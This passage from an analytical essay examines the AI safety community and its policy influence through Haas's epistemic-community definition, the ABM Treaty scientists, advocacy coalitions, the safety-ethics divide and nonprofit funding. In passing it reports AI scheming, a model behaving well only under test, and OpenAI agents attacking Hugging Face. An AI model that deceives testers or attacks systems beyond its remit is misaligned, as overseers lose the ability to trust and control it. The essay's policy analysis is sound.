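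Transformer also quotes researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat a mistake from research on apes and language 50 years ago. Scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior, and people who already expect AI to deceive its makers could do the same with AI. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and asked for better experiments.

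Members of the community have made some of the same criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. When asked about the community's mistakes, some interviewees named its insularity and others named its support for the leading AI companies, but there was no consensus. Their disagreement is some evidence against the charge of monoculture, although people can disagree about tactics while sharing the same basic picture of the danger.

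### A proposed code for safety research

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed rules that would address part of the problem in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that safety researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers because they are trying to prove that failures are absent. A developer can show that a model writes good code by having it write some. But to show that the model will never help with a biological weapon, the developer must rule out failures that nobody has seen, possibly in a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it.

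Navaie's code has eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data, report failed experiments, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. At least one independent team would have to try to disprove any major safety claim. Researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details, but would have to list what they withheld and explain why.

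Navaie checked ten published papers as a pilot. Nine discussed the limits of their findings in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its main claim. He judged the papers alone, and because he checked only ten, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. A larger study with a second judge is under way.

The code would be more reliable at catching weak experiments than at catching shared assumptions. A hostile team with the same training and funder as the original researchers might find a statistical error but never ask whether the experiment measured the right thing. Navaie's principle on "epistemic hygiene", which calls for audits by people from other disciplines, would help more with shared assumptions. Navaie acknowledges that adoption would also be difficult, because the first laboratory to follow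 the code would be at a disadvantage to rivals that didn't.

### Testing both sides against Haas's definition

The table applies Haas's four features to the safety community and to the open-source developers and academics who opposed SB 1047.

| Feature | Safety community | Open-source and academic opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Mostly shared: preventing catastrophe | Partly shared: openness and freedom to do research |
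| Causal beliefs | Mostly shared: more capable models bring greater dangers | Partly shared: harm comes mainly from how people use models |
| Standards of evidence | Disputed, with few independent checks | Mostly shared: published, repeatable results and evidence of harm |
| Policy aim | Shared in 2024, less so by 2026 | Shared opposition to one bill |

The safety community does best on causal beliefs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a short summary of the hypotheses his team investigated at the field's main funder: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Many lab employees seem to hold similar views. The journalist Jasmine Sun goes to AI workers' parties and interviews them off the record. According to Qureshi's write-up of a 2026 interview with her, many AI researchers expect mass job losses, and some think their technology might kill everyone, but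 they keep building it. Readers cannot check off-the-record interviews, but donations also suggest that lab employees hold similar views. Pho and Waldron found that OpenAI's politically active employees supported the same candidates as Anthropic's, despite the rivalry between the companies.

The community is much less united on what governments should do. Its members could agree to support SB 1047 because it was the only frontier bill close to passing. By 2026 they had more choices, from disclosure rules to a ban on superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complains that people had advised his campaign group, ControlAI, to talk to politicians about current issues rather than human extinction. He says the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on extinction anyway, and 112 supported its campaign. This suggests that the cautious advice was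 wrong about Britain, though supporting a campaign commits a politician to much less than voting for a bill.

The opponents did better on standards of evidence. Computer scientists have shared benchmarks, peer review and customs for releasing code, and many of them objected to SB 1047 because its supporters relied on forecasts. But the opponents otherwise had less in common. Fei-Fei Li wanted more public money for university research and offered to work on a different law, the R Street Institute wanted less government, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted no state law at all. The opponents included many experts, but opposing a bill is not enough of a shared policy aim to make them a rival epistemic community.

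The safety researchers roughly fit Haas's definition, although they have a serious weakness in how they test their claims. Their opponents mostly do not fit it, but the open-source developers among them might come closer if considered separately, because they share a belief that public inspection makes software safer and have decades of experience with it.

### The scientists behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

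Belfield compares the AI community with the American scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), published in the same special issue as Haas's essay, describes the group's role.

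These experts had concluded that defending a country against missiles could make it less safe, an idea most politicians found strange. If one side built defenses, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and in a crisis either might be tempted to strike first. The experts spread the idea through advisory posts in Washington and private meetings with Soviet scientists.

Scientists were never unanimous about missile defense. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued publicly in 1968 that cheap decoys could defeat a missile shield, while Edward Teller, another physicist, wanted to build one. In 1969 the Senate let the American system go ahead by a single vote. Scientists can therefore influence policy even when they disagree in public, although the system's cost also gave politicians a reason to limit it.

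The missile experts could measure their problem more easily than AI safety researchers can. Nobody could test a shield against a real nuclear attack, but engineers could estimate what a decoy and an interceptor would cost. The treaty's limits were also easy to check, because launchers and large radars were visible from satellites. AI safety researchers can measure what a model does in a test and how much computing power went into training it, but they have no agreed way to calculate the chance of losing control of it. The December 2026 bill to cap self-improvement depends on a quantity that even the companies may find hard to define.

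The two groups also differ in their independence. Many of the missile experts worked for universities, government laboratories or institutes with military funding, so they depended on the government they advised. But most of the shield's leading critics did not work for the firms that would build it. In AI, the people who know frontier models best usually work for the companies that a law would regulate, and often own shares in them.

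### Advocacy coalitions

The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed in the 1980s, suits this mixture of expertise and interest. In it, legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists form alliances that may last for decades. Members coordinate because they share beliefs about a policy, but they may join for different reasons and need not agree on standards of evidence.

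Sabatier distinguished three levels of belief. People hardly ever change their deepest values, and they rarely change their main positions on a subject, such as whether a state should regulate AI models before anyone is hurt. They compromise more easily on details, such as a reporting deadline or the size of a fine.

The history of the California bills fits this fairly well. Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and eventually the duty of care, but he kept introducing bills on the same subject. The R Street coalition also kept its main position and still asked for a veto after he amended the bill. The framework also includes unions and Hollywood actors, whom Haas's definition leaves out.

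Sabatier and his colleagues expected groups with material interests to change position more readily than groups that exist to promote a cause. OpenAI and Encode fit this pattern, though they are only one company and one nonprofit. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and then supported stricter rules, while Encode supported frontier AI laws throughout.

It is harder to tell how much Li changed her view. She opposed SB 1047 but later co-led a report that accepted more kinds of evidence than many of the bill's opponents had. Sabatier thought opposing coalitions could learn from each other when respected experts from both sides met in a professional setting, and the working group came close to this. But Li had earlier offered to work on a different law, so she may have changed her mind only about the details.

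The framework describes the state debate better than the idea of two rival epistemic communities, because only the supporters' coalition contained something close to one. The opponents' coalition contained individual experts and a large industry. But Sabatier recommended studying a subject for at least ten years, and Wiener published his first outline only in September 2023.

### Present harms and other kinds of expertise

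Neither coalition gave much of a role to AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces safety research to philosophers worried about human extinction and analyses how separate the two fields have become. In 6,442 papers from major conferences, more than 80 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. If the fields were the same size and researchers chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent. It would be higher if one field were much larger, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

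Critics think the safety community has drawn politicians' attention away from harms that are already happening. Ahmed told Hendrix in May 2024 that legislators were losing time on speculative risks when they could have tested solutions to existing problems. She gave the example of biological weapons, instructions for which had been online since the internet began. That example has become less convincing, because novices may not understand such instructions, and within a year OpenAI was warning that its models were close to giving them useful help.

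The broader claim about lost attention is hard to prove at the state level. State AI committees wrote far more about discrimination than about catastrophic risks, and California passed laws on automated decisions at work in the same period as its laws on frontier models. But SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, so it doesn't help someone who loses a job because of a biased model.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. This definition would cover biased hiring software as well as escaped models, and they note that it conflicts with how many safety organisations describe their work. A wider definition might bring the two fields together, but it would also make the safety community less like an epistemic community, because its members would agree on less.

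Other critics object that computer scientists have too much say. Jenna Burrell, who has a computer science degree, told Hendrix that it was dangerous for democracy to let the people who build a technology make all the decisions about it. Sociologists, for example, may know more than engineers about why staff keep quiet about a fault, which matters for whistleblower clauses and incident reports.

The field has responded to some extent. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that safety research has expanded into governance and the study of whole systems, including the people who operate them. Newsom's choice of advisers also changed. The three leaders of his 2025 report included a computer scientist and a dean of computing, while his 2026 advisers included a sociologist, a political theorist and a legal scholar.

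### Who pays the safety nonprofits

Safety nonprofits depend heavily on Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), a post on a forum for effective altruists, it gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other donor. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff wrote that they expected about $1 billion in AI grants from the couple's foundation in 2026.

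A dominant donor can influence legislation without contacting a legislator, because a proposal has a better chance if someone is paid to work on it full time. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it served Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Her accusation doesn't prove the motive, since a donor may just think a pause is a bad idea. But when one donor provides nearly all the money, that donor's opinion of a policy matters a great deal.

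Coefficient Giving has said that too much of the field's funding comes from it and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". Many of its main grantees also want most of their money to come from elsewhere. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends the spending by arguing that governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that groups such as Redwood Research would not exist without donors.

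Redwood is a good example for him. It received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. No state agency was ready to investigate after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

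Future funding may come increasingly from the labs' own shareholders. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees could not sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

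Some of this money will probably go to groups that examine Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, has pointed out that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum post, describes a circle in which effective altruists joined AI companies to make them safer, grew rich, and now fund the organisations that oversee those companies. This can discourage harsh criticism even if nobody intends any harm.

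Founders who promise to give their shares away are no longer tempted by personal wealth, but they still want a high share price. A founder who plans to spend $10 billion on malaria nets, for example, has a strong and perhaps admirable reason to dislike a law that would halve that sum. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the same founders' pledges at about $38 billion. The pledges had nearly tripled in value by November and could fall just as quickly.

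TNW argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies will depend on the companies' valuations, and that a crash would cut the budget for investigators when the public needed them most. This is still a forecast, because Moskovitz and Tuna made most of their money from Facebook. Donors could reduce the risk by setting money aside while valuations are high.

Some nonprofits have rules against such conflicts. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on donations from lab employees. Under SB 813, California officials may soon have to decide whether a nonprofit that relies on gifts from Anthropic's employees is independent of Anthropic.
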